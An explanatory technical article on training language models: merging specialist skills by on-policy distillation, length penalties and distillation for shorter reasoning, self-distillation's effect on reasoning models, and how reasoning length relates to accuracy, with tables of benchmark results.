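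Reinforcement learning can also follow distillation. After distillation, NVIDIA used RLHF and reinforcement learning on long documents, programming contests and software engineering. *M3OPD-Reasoner* (2026), a training recipe for models that also read images, applies mixed reinforcement learning to an already distilled student, aiming to make it outperform its teachers.

### Teachers the same size as the student

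In most of these pipelines, the teachers are versions of the student with different training, so they have the same number of parameters. In Qwen3, by contrast, large models taught small ones. Readers therefore can't infer a model's size or running cost from the word "distilled". Among distilled models, MiMo-V2-Flash has 309 billion parameters, of which it uses 15 billion for each token, and the larger version of DeepSeek-V4 has 1.6 trillion.

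Smaller models can still benefit from large outside teachers at an earlier stage. Nemotron-Cascade 2 has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token. Before its reinforcement learning, NVIDIA fine-tuned it on millions of solutions by larger models from other developers, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. This off-policy distillation came before the on-policy distillation from the model's own checkpoints.

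Merging doesn't always preserve everything the specialists can do. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* compares the student with the best teacher for each test:

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 89.3% | 93.9% | 94.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 77.5% | 82.6% | 83.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 67.8% | 74.2% | 73.4% |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 42.5% | 51.7% | 45.4% |
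| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1% | 90.1% (the student itself) | 86.2% |

The student roughly matched its teachers in mathematics and programming, but on BrowseComp it closed less than a third of the gap. Its creative writing got worse, even though its teacher for that skill was an earlier version of itself. The BrowseComp result means a developer may have a specialist model that is clearly better at a particular task than the model it releases. Evaluators who test only the released model would miss this, which matters if the task is dangerous.

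### What the reports leave open

Technical reports are good evidence of what a developer built but much weaker evidence of which step caused an improvement, because developers change many things at once. DeepSeek-V4 replaced one of V3.2's training stages with distillation, but it also differs in architecture, size and training text, so comparing the two finished models can't show whether the replacement helped.

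In a closer comparison from NVIDIA's report, Nemotron-Cascade 2 scored 87.2% on LiveCodeBench, while the earlier Nemotron-3-Nano, which comes from the same base model, scored 68.3%. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence for their combination of cascaded training and distillation. But the two models also had different fine-tuning data, so part of the gain may have come before any reinforcement learning.

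The reports also reveal little about closed models, whose developers release neither the parameters nor a full training recipe. The reports don't show whether OpenAI or Google merges specialists in the same way, but they sometimes show how closed models influence open ones. For GLM-5's reinforcement learning in mathematics and science, Z.ai chose problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve.

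### A controlled comparison of ways to merge skills

To test whether distillation is the better way to merge skills, researchers have to start from one model and change only the merging method. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *MOPD* with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion for each token. Many of them work at Xiaomi, which developed the distillation method. They fine-tuned the base model and then used reinforcement learning to train three specialists from it, one each in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering.

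They compared distillation from these specialists with mixed reinforcement learning, cascaded training, fine-tuning on the specialists' solutions and two ways of merging parameters. One averages the specialists' parameters. The other, task arithmetic, calculates how each specialist's parameters changed during training and adds those changes to the starting model.

To put the subjects on one scale, Ma and colleagues calculated

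normalised score = (merged model − starting model) / (specialist − starting model)

for each subject and averaged the three results. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting model, and 1 means matching the specialists. In software engineering, for example, distillation raised accuracy from 35.8% to 50.4% and the specialist reached 51.2%, so the score is 14.6/15.4, or 0.95.

| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | IFBench | IFEval | SWE-bench Verified | Normalised score |
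|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 45.4% | 54.5% | 42.7% | 84.2% | 35.8% | 0 |
| Specialist in each subject | 54.8% | 63.7% | 78.4% | 95.5% | 51.2% | 1 |
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 51.5% | 65.3% | 77.9% | 93.8% | 50.4% | 0.94 |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 52.7% | 63.8% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 48.8% | 0.88 |
| Task arithmetic | 49.4% | 64.0% | 78.2% | 95.8% | 48.8% | 0.86 |
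| Fine-tuning on specialists' solutions | 51.6% | 63.4% | 81.0% | 93.4% | 45.8% | 0.82 |
| Cascaded training | 48.5% | 61.9% | 77.1% | 95.8% | 47.8% | 0.78 |
| Averaging parameters | 47.8% | 59.6% | 53.7% | 88.8% | 39.6% | 0.33 |

Distillation had the highest overall score and the most even results, recovering between 91% and 95% of the specialists' gain in every subject. Simple averaging did far worse. Distillation's lead over mixed reinforcement learning is less certain, because it came top on only two of the five tests and its 1.6-point lead on SWE-bench Verified amounts to eight of 500 tasks, with one attempt at each. The experiment shows that distillation can merge skills about as well as the best alternatives, and perhaps slightly better.

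Distillation used at least as many attempts as mixed reinforcement learning when the specialists' training is included. The distilled student reached its best level after about 25,000 attempts in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, while mixed reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each subject. But training the specialists had already taken about 150,000 to 175,000 attempts per subject.

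The practical advantage is that separate teams can train the specialists at the same time, each with its own methods. If one run fails, only that team has to start again.

Ma and colleagues also tested whether Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger and more capable outside model, would be a better teacher than the mathematics specialist. The student's score on the 2026 AIME fell from 54.5% before training to 51.6%. When they used the teacher's 64 most likely tokens at each position, instead of only the token the student wrote, training collapsed and the score fell to 0.4%. With the original specialist, both versions had worked about equally well, so DeepSeek's reason for comparing the whole vocabulary may not apply to every model.

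The larger teacher's probabilities started much further from the student's than the specialist's did, with a reverse KL of about 0.19 per token compared with 0.04. This agrees with Hong and colleagues' finding that a teacher's benchmark score is a poor predictor of how much a student will learn from it. It also gives developers a reason to use teachers that share the student's origin.

### Beyond what the teachers practised

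All five tests in that comparison cover subjects in which the specialists had trained. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, studied performance outside the training material. They started with Qwen3-8B, already a capable reasoning model, and used reinforcement learning to train three specialists on different sets of mathematics problems. They then distilled one or more specialists back into the original model.

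Students with a single specialist teacher averaged 97% of their teachers' scores on school mathematics and MATH-500, but on harder contests (AMC 2023 and the 2024 and 2025 AIME) they did worse than before training.

| Training | Average change on the harder contests |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on one problem set | −11.4 points |
| Distillation from one specialist | −8.6 points |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | −15.7 points |
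| Distillation from two or three specialists | −11.2 points |
| Distillation from the larger Qwen3-32B | −3.0 points |

Distillation also hurt performance, though less than reinforcement learning did. Weak teachers can't fully explain this, because the student got worse even though Qwen3-32B generally outperformed it on the harder contests.

Wang and colleagues sorted the tests in a way that exaggerates part of this pattern. They counted a test as outside the training range if at least one specialist scored no more than 97% of the starting model's result on it, so the definition guaranteed some loss among the specialists. A smaller experiment avoids this by using invented arithmetic problems, whose difficulty depends on the number of operations. The teacher trained on problems with 11 to 14 operations. Its student gained 93% to 96% as much as the teacher on problems of that length, but only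 76% to 86% as much on those with 15 to 17 operations.

Skills learned separately may also fail to combine. Wang and colleagues distilled one teacher for programming and another for long documents into the same student. The student improved on all three tests of the separate skills, but its score on questions about large collections of code stayed at 44%, while the teachers scored 50% and 58%. That test has only 50 questions, so the student was three questions behind the weaker teacher. When they paired programming with tool use, the student improved on the combined task, SWE-bench Verified, from 6.6% to 8.1%, but its teacher reached 9.8%.

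Broader training data helped. When Wang and colleagues replaced a tenth of the school mathematics problems with more varied ones and kept Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the student beat the starting model on all five mathematics tests. Large developers train on far more varied material than a single set of school problems, so their models may lose much less than these students.

Distillation isn't always better than mixed reinforcement learning at combining skills. In experiments with a very small model trained on invented arithmetic operations, students taught by specialists levelled off at 80% to 90% on combinations they had not practised, and mixed reinforcement learning eventually overtook them. Wang and colleagues suggest that rewards for correct answers can correct mistakes that an imperfect teacher would pass on.

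Ma and colleagues' score of 0.94 measures how well a student model keeps its teachers' skills on familiar kinds of tasks. To find out whether a merged model can write code while working through a long document, an evaluator has to test the two skills together, because good scores on each one separately don't show that the model can combine them.

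## Experiments in training models to reason in fewer tokens

The training methods described so far aim to make models more accurate. Reinforcement learning often makes their answers longer too, and users pay for the extra tokens. Researchers have tried to shorten reasoning traces by adding a length penalty to the reward or by distilling from shorter traces. Both approaches can cut token use by a quarter or more, often with little apparent loss of accuracy. But the loss depends on the test's token budget, and some models trained to reason in fewer tokens do better than the originals at small budgets but worse at large ones.

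### Why reinforcement learning lengthens traces

R1-Zero's reward did not depend on response length, which may be why its responses grew longer as it trained. With such a reward, if working out 4 + 3 × 5 a second time doubles the length of the trace and raises the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 91%, training favours the longer trace. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Difficulty-aware Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that this kind of reward causes overthinking, which is reasoning that continues after it has stopped helping, or that turns a correct answer into a wrong one. In their example, Qwen3-4B used 853 tokens to answer whether 3.8 or 3.11 is larger, while GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, used 13.

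GRPO can add a bias of its own. *Think Dense, Not Long* (Peng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that divides each attempt's contribution by its number of tokens. Suppose two wrong attempts both have an advantage of −0.58, but one is 1,000 tokens long and the other is 10,000. Each token of the short attempt gets a push of −0.00058, and each token of the long one gets a tenth of that. This version of GRPO therefore discourages long failures less per token than short ones. Among correct attempts, the division favors short ones, because each of their tokens gets a stronger positive push. The division is therefore unlikely to fully explain why R1-Zero's traces kept growing as its accuracy rose.

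Reinforcement learning doesn't always lengthen traces. Peng and colleagues used it to train DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model without an explicit length penalty, and the model's average output over four mathematics tests fell from 6,612 to 6,061 tokens. The model's traces were already long before this training, which cut off every attempt at 8,192 tokens. An attempt that reaches the limit before giving an answer earns no reward, so the limit penalizes length.

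Technical faults can also push models towards short answers. *DeepSeek-V4* explains that if a developer restarts interrupted attempts from the beginning, short attempts will be overrepresented in the training data and the model will learn to write less. With a 2% chance of interruption in every 1,000 tokens (an invented figure), a 2,000-token attempt would finish undisturbed 96% of the time and a 50,000-token attempt only 36%. DeepSeek avoids this bias by saving every token as the model writes it and resuming interrupted attempts from the last saved token.

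### What a simple penalty rewards

The obvious way to discourage long traces is to charge for them:

reward = correctness − 0.5 × (length / 16,000)

where correctness is 1 or 0. The table applies this formula to two invented problems.

| Problem and attempt | Chance of success | Average penalty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 16,000 tokens | 30% | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Hard, gives up after 1,000 tokens | 0% | 0.03 | −0.03 |
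| Easy, 4,000 tokens | 95% | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| Easy, 1,000 tokens | 90% | 0.03 | 0.87 |

On the hard problem, the model gets more reward for giving up than for trying, so it learns to give up. This remains true until the long attempt succeeds about 47% of the time. On the easy problem, the model learns to use 3,000 fewer tokens, which lowers its accuracy by five points.

A smaller penalty doesn't work for both problems. If the weight is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the long attempt at the hard problem earns 0.20 and becomes worth making. But on the easy problem, the 4,000-token attempt earns more than the short one, so the penalty no longer saves tokens. A still harder problem, with a 5% chance of success, would still be worth abandoning.

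### Penalties that depend on difficulty

Applying the length penalty only to correct attempts removes the incentive to give up. Under the original penalty, a correct 16,000-token attempt would receive a reward of 0.5 and a wrong one 0, so trying would yield 0.15 on average and giving up would yield 0.

Peng and colleagues show that this version still has a flaw when the training algorithm compares attempts within a group. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct, with lengths of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The six wrong attempts receive no length penalty, which lowers the group's baseline to the equivalent of 3,000 tokens. The 8,000-token solution therefore loses reward for its length, although it is shorter than the correct solutions' average of 12,000 tokens.

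Their fix compares the length of each correct attempt only with the lengths of the other correct attempts. It then multiplies the length penalty by the share of attempts that succeeded, so the penalty applies at a quarter of its strength when two of eight attempts are correct and at full strength when all eight are. The table shows results for DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student model on GSM8K (school mathematics), the 2025 AIME and the average of four tests, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per answer.

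| Training | GSM8K | Tokens | AIME 2025 | Tokens | Average | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2% | 1,683 | 21.9% | 12,158 | 65.0% | 6,612 |
| Reinforcement learning, no penalty | 85.1% | 1,921 | 25.0% | 11,202 | 68.1% | 6,061 |
| Simple penalty | 76.1% | 421 | 23.3% | 10,160 | 64.6% | 4,747 |
| Penalty adjusted to difficulty | 85.0% | 1,211 | 26.5% | 9,616 | 68.5% | 4,908 |

The fairest comparison is with reinforcement learning without a penalty, because that training alone raised accuracy by about three points. The model trained with the adjusted penalty used 19% fewer tokens than this baseline, at about the same accuracy. The simple penalty lowered accuracy most on the easiest test, where it cut traces by three-quarters and accuracy fell nine points below the baseline's. This result resembles the easy problem in the invented example more than the hard one.

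The adjustment for difficulty mattered most on the AIME. When Peng and colleagues kept the comparison among correct attempts but held the strength of the penalty constant, accuracy on MATH-500 hardly changed, while accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell from 26.5% to 21.9%. That is a difference of about one and a half problems out of 30, averaged over 16 attempts at each.

A length penalty that takes difficulty into account can be harsher on hard problems. Wan and colleagues estimate a question's difficulty from the length and correctness of a strong model's answer. Their published formula penalizes each token up to 2.6 times as heavily for the hardest questions as for those of average difficulty. At the highest difficulty, a correct answer of 4,500 tokens receives a reward of −0.30 and a wrong answer of 100 tokens receives −0.23, so the formula can still reward giving up over solving the problem.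 They report shorter traces without a loss of accuracy, so such cases may have been rare in their training.

### A target length for each question

Another repair is to penalise only the tokens beyond a reasonable length for the question. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, estimate that length from eight attempts. They assume that the lengths of all attempts follow a bell curve with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and that the lengths of the correct ones follow another with mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂. If the correct lengths vary less, the chance of success is highest at

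target = (σ₁²μ₂ − σ₂²μ₁) / (σ₁² − σ₂²)

Suppose all attempts average 8,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 3,000, and the correct ones average 7,000 with a standard deviation of 2,000. The target is then 6,200 tokens. If the correct attempts averaged 9,000 tokens instead, the target would be 9,800, and the penalty would apply only to very long solutions. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the bell curves are a strong simplification, and eight attempts give only a rough estimate of either curve.

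SmartThinker also prevents a correct attempt from getting a negative advantage, which can easily happen under the simple penalty on correct attempts. If six of eight attempts are correct at 4,000 tokens, one is correct at 16,000 and one is wrong, the group's average reward is 0.72. The long solution gets a reward of 0.50, so training makes it less likely even though it is correct. SmartThinker reduces the weight of the penalty for each group until no correct attempt falls below the average. The penalty therefore disappears when every attempt is correct, the case in which Peng and colleagues apply theirs at full strength.

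| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 1.5B student | 60.7% | 61.9% | 9,980 | 5,169 |
| DeepSeek's 7B student | 73.1% | 74.5% | 8,463 | 5,382 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 88.5% | 89.0% | 13,040 | 7,747 |

These are averages over MATH-500, the 2025 AIME and the AMC 2023 contest, with four attempts per problem and a limit of 32,768 tokens. ShorterBetter, an earlier method that uses the shortest correct attempt as its target, cut the 1.5-billion-parameter student's output to 2,327 tokens, but accuracy fell to 52.3%. The shortest correct attempt in a group may be short by luck, and training towards it teaches the model to skip steps it usually needs.

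Hu and colleagues trained their models only on mathematics, but the smallest model also produced shorter output on programming tests. Its output was 28% shorter on LiveCodeBench and 35% shorter on HumanEval, with slightly higher accuracy on both.

### Charging only for what follows the answer

*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) describes a penalty on the checking a model does after it finds the correct answer. If the final answer is correct, the penalty equals the share of the trace that comes after the correct answer first appears. For example, if the correct answer is 19 and a trace reaches it after 600 tokens, then continues for another 400, the penalty is 0.4. If the model first writes 35 and then corrects it to 19, the tokens it spends finding the mistake are not penalized.

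The researchers first fine-tuned most of their models on traces without the summary that usually precedes the final answer. For Qwen3-8B, this alone saved 10% of tokens with no loss of accuracy. After reinforcement learning with the penalty, the average over seven tests in mathematics, science, programming and other subjects changed as follows:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
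|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.9% | 48.3% | 7,619 | 5,918 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.9% | 68.7% | 8,298 | 5,918 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.8% | 72.2% | 7,294 | 4,372 |
| DeepSeek's 7B student | 50.3% | 50.7% | 6,272 | 4,612 |

Three of the four models became slightly less accurate. One likely reason is that the training program has access to the correct answer but the model doesn't, so a model that learns to stop soon after its first answer will sometimes stop at a wrong one. The penalty also does nothing to shorten the reasoning before the first answer. Because it is a proportion of the whole trace, the penalty for 400 tokens of checking is 0.4 after a 600-token solution but only 0.2 after a 1,600-token one.

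### Training three effort modes

A developer can also train one model to reason at several lengths. DeepSeek-V4 has two reasoning modes, High and Max, and a Non-think mode that answers without a reasoning trace. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek gave the specialist for each mode its own length penalty and context window, the most text a model can handle at once. Max had a weaker length penalty and a longer window than High. In Max mode, the prompt also begins by telling the model to break the problem down fully, test its logic and write out every step it considers.

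| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Non-think | High | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 82.9% | 87.1% | 87.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 7.7% | 34.5% | 37.7% |
| HMMT, February 2026 (mathematics) | 31.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| Apex (very hard mathematics) | 0.4% | 27.4% | 38.3% |

DeepSeek ran these tests with windows of 8,000, 128,000 and 384,000 tokens for the three modes. Max differs from High in its window size as well as its training and instructions, so the 11-point difference on Apex doesn't show how much High would have gained from a larger window alone.

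### Distilling shorter traces

Researchers can use distillation to shorten traces without designing a reward. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) collected about 283,000 correct solutions from each of two large teachers in June 2026. They had two other models, Llama-3.3-70B and Ministral-3-14B, rewrite the traces to between 9% and 21% of their original number of characters on average. They then fine-tuned four students on the original or the compressed traces. The table gives the students' overall accuracy with a 397-billion-parameter Qwen teacher and full fine-tuning.

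| Student | Original traces | Compressed by Llama | Compressed by Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 53.2% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.5% | 66.5% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6% | 83.4% | 81.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.5% | 76.9% | 75.4% |

Student models trained on the original traces were the most accurate in every comparison, for both teachers and under both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Students trained on compressed traces kept up to 96% of that accuracy, finished training 2 to 7.6 times as fast, and wrote reasoning that was 3 to 19 times shorter. Each student made a single pass over its data, so those given compressed traces trained on 12% to 30% as many tokens. More passes might have narrowed the accuracy gap.

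Even the 0.8-billion-parameter student did better with the original traces, whereas Li and colleagues found that such small students learned more from short ones. The results may differ because this experiment's training set was much larger than the 7,500 questions Li and colleagues used.

To test whether rewriting the traces helped or shortening them was enough, Griot and colleagues cut the original traces off at the length of Ministral's versions. Truncation was clearly worse than rewriting for the Llama student and for the smallest student trained with LoRA. For the two larger students, it gave about the same accuracy as Ministral's rewrites, but never better accuracy than Llama's rewrites. Removing the reasoning altogether was worse still. The best student trained on answers alone scored 78.1%, against 86.2% with the original traces.

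A student model doesn't always become as brief as the traces it learns from. *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that students trained on compressed versions of long traces still reason at length, so they save fewer tokens in use than the compression suggests. In *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation*, for example, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B rewrite the traces of a smaller student, Qwen3-1.7B, then trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities on the rewritten text. Rewriting removed 93% of the tokens in a sample of 100 questions, but after training, the student's average output fell by only about 26%, from 8,200 to 6,100 tokens.

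The student's average pass@4 over five tests rose from 68.2% to 71.3%, though pass@4 can rise even when a model becomes less reliable. Ordinary on-policy distillation with the same teacher raised pass@4 by a similar amount but lengthened the student's output to 11,800 tokens, so distilling from a larger model doesn't by itself make a student concise.

### Learning from a copy that has seen the solution

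On-policy self-distillation is on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a copy of the student with a worked solution in its prompt, while the student's prompt contains only the problem. The method doesn't need a larger model, and the solution should make the copy a better judge than the student.

In July 2026, Kaur, Ri and colleagues reported in a Princeton University study, *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, that on-policy self-distillation can make reasoning models worse. They trained five models on 15,000 mathematics problems, limiting each attempt to 4,096 tokens. They tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and the February 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament, with 16 attempts per problem and a budget of 38,912 tokens.

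| Model | Before | After | Average change over three runs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 30.8% | −5.8 points (−8.4 to −3.4) |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.4% | −5.5 points (−8.1 to −3.1) |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% | −5.7 points (−8.4 to −3.3) |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 72.0% | 68.3% | −3.9 points (−6.4 to −1.3) |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 61.2% | 60.4% | −1.4 points (−3.1 to +0.2) |

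In the main run, scores fell by 0.8 to 6.4 points. Kaur and colleagues repeated the training twice with different random seeds, and all 15 trained models scored below their originals. OLMo's drop is small enough to be due to chance.

Whether training improved a model's score depended on the token budget. A capability curve plots a model's score against the number of tokens it may use, and for several models the curves from before and after training crossed. At budgets of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the trained models often matched or beat the originals, but at 32,000 and above they matched them or fell behind. Training had shortened the responses, from an average of 19,400 tokens to about 15,400 at the largest budget. A shorter response is more likely to reach an answer before a small budget runs out, while a large budget gave the original models room to finish and to correct more of their mistakes.

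### What causes the loss

The short attempts used in training are an obvious possible cause, since they were limited to 4,096 tokens and the test allowed almost ten times as many. Kaur and colleagues checked this by training Qwen3-1.7B with other teachers under the same 4,096-token training limit.

| Teacher for Qwen3-1.7B | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, problem only | 39.2% |
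| Qwen3-8B, with the solution | 35.0% |
| Copy of the student, with the solution | 30.8% |

Showing the larger teacher the solution turned a small gain into a loss. The 4.2-point difference between the two versions is well outside the margin of error, so the limit on training attempts can't be the only cause. Showing the teacher the solution mainly affected how reliably the student solved problems. With 16 attempts at each problem, the student whose teacher didn't see solutions solved 62 of the 90 problems, and the other student solved 61.

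Other controls support the same conclusion. When the copy was given only the final answer instead of the full solution, the models stayed closer to their original length and lost less accuracy at large budgets. When Kaur and colleagues switched reasoning off during training and back on for the test, Qwen3-4B scored 59.0%, almost exactly its original score, compared with 53.2% when reasoning was on during training. The harm therefore seems to come from grading reasoning traces with information that the student won't have.

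Kaur and colleagues also argue that self-distillation helps ordinary instruction-following models more reliably than reasoning models, but their results are mixed. After training on Countdown, a number puzzle, two instruction-following models gained 0.6 points each, within the margin of error. The only clear change in the average score was a 1.6-point gain for a reasoning model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. The contrast was much larger in a separate experiment with mathematics tests, where the instruction-following version of Qwen3-4B rose from 44.0% to 48.0% and the reasoning version fell from 61.1% to 56.0%.

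Their proposed explanation is that the training discourages the student from reconsidering its work. Suppose a student writes "4 + 3 = 7, and 7 × 5 = 35. Wait". A useful teacher would give "Wait" a high probability, because it may lead the student to find the mistake. A teacher with the solution in its prompt has little need to check the work, so it may give "Wait" a low probability. Training then makes the student less likely to write the word in later problems, when it has no solution to rely on.

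Kaur and colleagues found this pattern when they compared how teachers with and without the solution scored the same attempts. In an attempt that ended in a wrong answer, the teacher with the solution gave "wait" a signal of −4.97, meaning it assigned the word a probability about 140 times lower than the student did. It also penalised "but" and "Maybe" in an attempt that went on to reach the correct answer. Without the solution, the teacher tended to favour such words.

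They then counted the positions where the teacher's most likely token had a probability below 25%, which they call forks because the reasoning could go several ways. For the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, adding the solution lowered the median share of forks from 8.3% to 3.5%. For the instruction-following version, the median stayed near 6%.

The trained students wrote fewer of these words. Qwen3-1.7B wrote "wait" 3.85 times per 1,000 tokens before training, 3.79 times after learning from the larger teacher without the solution, and 2.54 times after learning from the same teacher when it had the solution. Across the five self-distilled models, words that signal backtracking fell only from 6.45 to 6.29 per 1,000 tokens, so most of the drop in their total number came from shorter traces.

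Such words can affect accuracy. When Hu, Lu and colleagues blocked them in a model distilled from R1, its score on the 2024 AIME fell by about 11 points. But Kaur and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the loss of reconsideration caused the lower scores. Researchers could test this directly by keeping the solution in the teacher's prompt, removing the penalty at the forks and checking whether accuracy recovered.

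The problem may also occur with teachers that have not seen a solution. Kaur and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with a copy of itself that was told to be concise but was not given a solution. The trained model's answers became shorter and its accuracy improved at small token budgets, but at large ones it was still less accurate than the original model.

### Which budgets an efficiency claim covers

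Kaur and colleagues' results suggest that studies using a single token limit may misjudge how shortened models compare with the originals. Hu and colleagues reported that SmartThinker raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 from 69.2% to 71.7% on the 2025 AIME with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The original model used an average of 21,662 tokens, so it probably hit the limit on some attempts. Kaur and colleagues measured the original at 80.4% with a limit of 38,912 tokens. The studies used different numbers of attempts and different sampling settings, so the higher limit may explain only part of the 11-point difference. Still, SmartThinker's gain could come partly from finishing more often, and the shortened model might score below the original if both had a higher limit.

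The same concern applies to Peng and colleagues' limit of 16,384 tokens, since the original model averaged 12,158 tokens on the 2025 AIME. Griot and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens, and student models trained on the original traces reached that limit on up to 15% of questions. A larger budget could widen these models' lead over those trained on compressed traces, and a smaller one could reverse it.

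Testing a model at several token budgets helps only if the range is wide enough. *Correct, Concise and Complete* combines scores at many budgets into one measure, but stops at the original model's average length, which excludes the budgets where longer reasoning could help most. Qwen3-8B improved by five points on this measure, although its accuracy at the full budget fell by 1.2 points. Qwen3-1.7B got worse on both.

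Showing that training saves tokens without losing accuracy therefore requires testing the original and retrained models over the same range of token budgets, from the smallest that users are likely to set up to the point where the original model's score stops rising. In the Princeton study, a developer who stopped testing at a budget of 8,000 tokens could have concluded that self-distillation had improved the models.

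## How reasoning length relates to accuracy in finished models

Further training usually changes both a model's accuracy and the length of its traces, which makes it hard to tell what effect length has by itself. Researchers can isolate length better by comparing a finished model's longer and shorter reasoning without changing its parameters. Many conclude that accuracy follows an inverted U, rising with length to a peak and then falling. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies consistently find such a curve. But those studies use different designs. Some sort a model's answers by length, some cut its traces short, and some give it different token budgets.

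### Sorting answers by length

In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) had four models answer each of 150 MATH-500 problems three times. They sorted each model's 450 answers by length and divided them into ten groups of 45.

| Answers by length | DeepSeek-R1 | R1's 7B student | QwQ-32B | Qwen3-30B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest tenth | 80.0% | 84.4% | 84.4% | 93.3% |
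| 2nd | 91.1% | 71.1% | 84.4% | 100.0% |
| 3rd | 93.3% | 91.1% | 80.0% | 88.9% |
| 4th | 93.3% | 84.4% | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| 5th | 84.4% | 86.7% | 80.0% | 75.6% |
| 6th | 84.4% | 68.9% | 73.3% | 75.6% |
| 7th | 84.4% | 73.3% | 75.6% | 71.1% |
| 8th | 80.0% | 75.6% | 66.7% | 75.6% |
| 9th | 62.2% | 51.1% | 66.7% | 68.9% |
| Longest tenth | 44.4% | 24.4% | 73.3% | 84.4% |

For R1 and its student, accuracy roughly follows an inverted U as answers get longer, with a steep drop among the longest. The Qwen3 model's accuracy fell by 31 points between the second length group and the ninth, then recovered in the longest, although Zhai and colleagues call its curve essentially flat. With only 45 answers in a group, chance can move a score near 75% by about 13 points in either direction, so the smaller rises and falls mean little.

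Harder problems lead to both longer traces and more mistakes, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that long reasoning causes the mistakes. In the invented example below, a model gives 100 answers to easy problems and 100 to hard ones. It uses about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and about 10,000 on hard ones, and extra tokens improve its accuracy on both.

| Problems and answers | Tokens | Accuracy |
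|---|---|---|
| Easy, shorter answers | 1,500 | 90% |
| Easy, longer answers | 2,500 | 95% |
| Hard, shorter answers | 8,000 | 30% |
| Hard, longer answers | 12,000 | 40% |

Someone who sorted all 400 answers by length, without knowing which problems were hard, would see accuracy rise from 90% to 95% and then fall sharply. The shorter half would average 92.5% and the longer half 35%. Difficulty is a confounder here because it affects both length and accuracy, so length looks harmful even though it is helping.

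In the real data, differences in problem difficulty could easily confound the relationship between length and accuracy. R1's traces averaged 299 words on prealgebra problems and 1,608 on counting and probability. Comparing several answers to the same problem would remove the effect of difficulty, but mistakes could still cause longer traces, because a model that takes a wrong turn early may write more when it is stuck. Zhai and colleagues interpret R1's longest traces as a sign that the model is struggling.

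The output limit may also account for part of the drop. Zhai and colleagues capped answers at 8,192 tokens, and a model that runs out of tokens before answering gets no credit. In the longest group, answers averaged 4,525 words for R1 and 4,727 for its student. One word of mathematical notation can take several tokens, so many of these answers may have hit the cap. The Qwen3 model's longest answers averaged 8,898 words, too many to fit in 8,192 tokens, so the cap evidently didn't limit that model in the same way. This could help explain why its accuracy held up in the longest group while R1's fell sharply.

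### Cutting traces short

Truncation comes closer to an experiment. The researcher takes a trace the model has already written, deletes everything after a certain point and makes the model answer from what is left. The question and the remaining text are the same as in the full trace, so the question's difficulty can't explain a change in the answer.

Zhai and colleagues used truncation to measure how much of a correct trace is redundant. They looked for the earliest step after which the model could give the correct answer, and counted everything later as redundant. Across their four models and two mathematics tests, the redundant share averaged between 61% and 93%. In one case, R1 had to find a + b, given that log x² is defined for x < a or x > b. Its first step established that x can be anything except 0, which makes a and b both 0. R1 then wrote 85 more steps, deriving the result again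 and discussing which base the logarithm had. But it needed all 45 of its steps on a problem about converting between number bases.

A large redundant share doesn't mean the model could have stopped early. Some "redundant" traces belong to problems the model can solve with hardly any written reasoning, so the text before the cut may contribute little. When Zhai and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini answer from the same shortened traces, the redundant share on MATH-500 fell from 91% to 31% for the Qwen3 model, and from 69% to 58% for R1. The model also can't detect when it has reached the correct answer. When they stopped R1 as soon as two consecutive steps ended with the same number, it wrote 68% fewer words, but accuracy fell from 72.5% to 32.5% because R1 often repeats intermediate results before it finishes a calculation.

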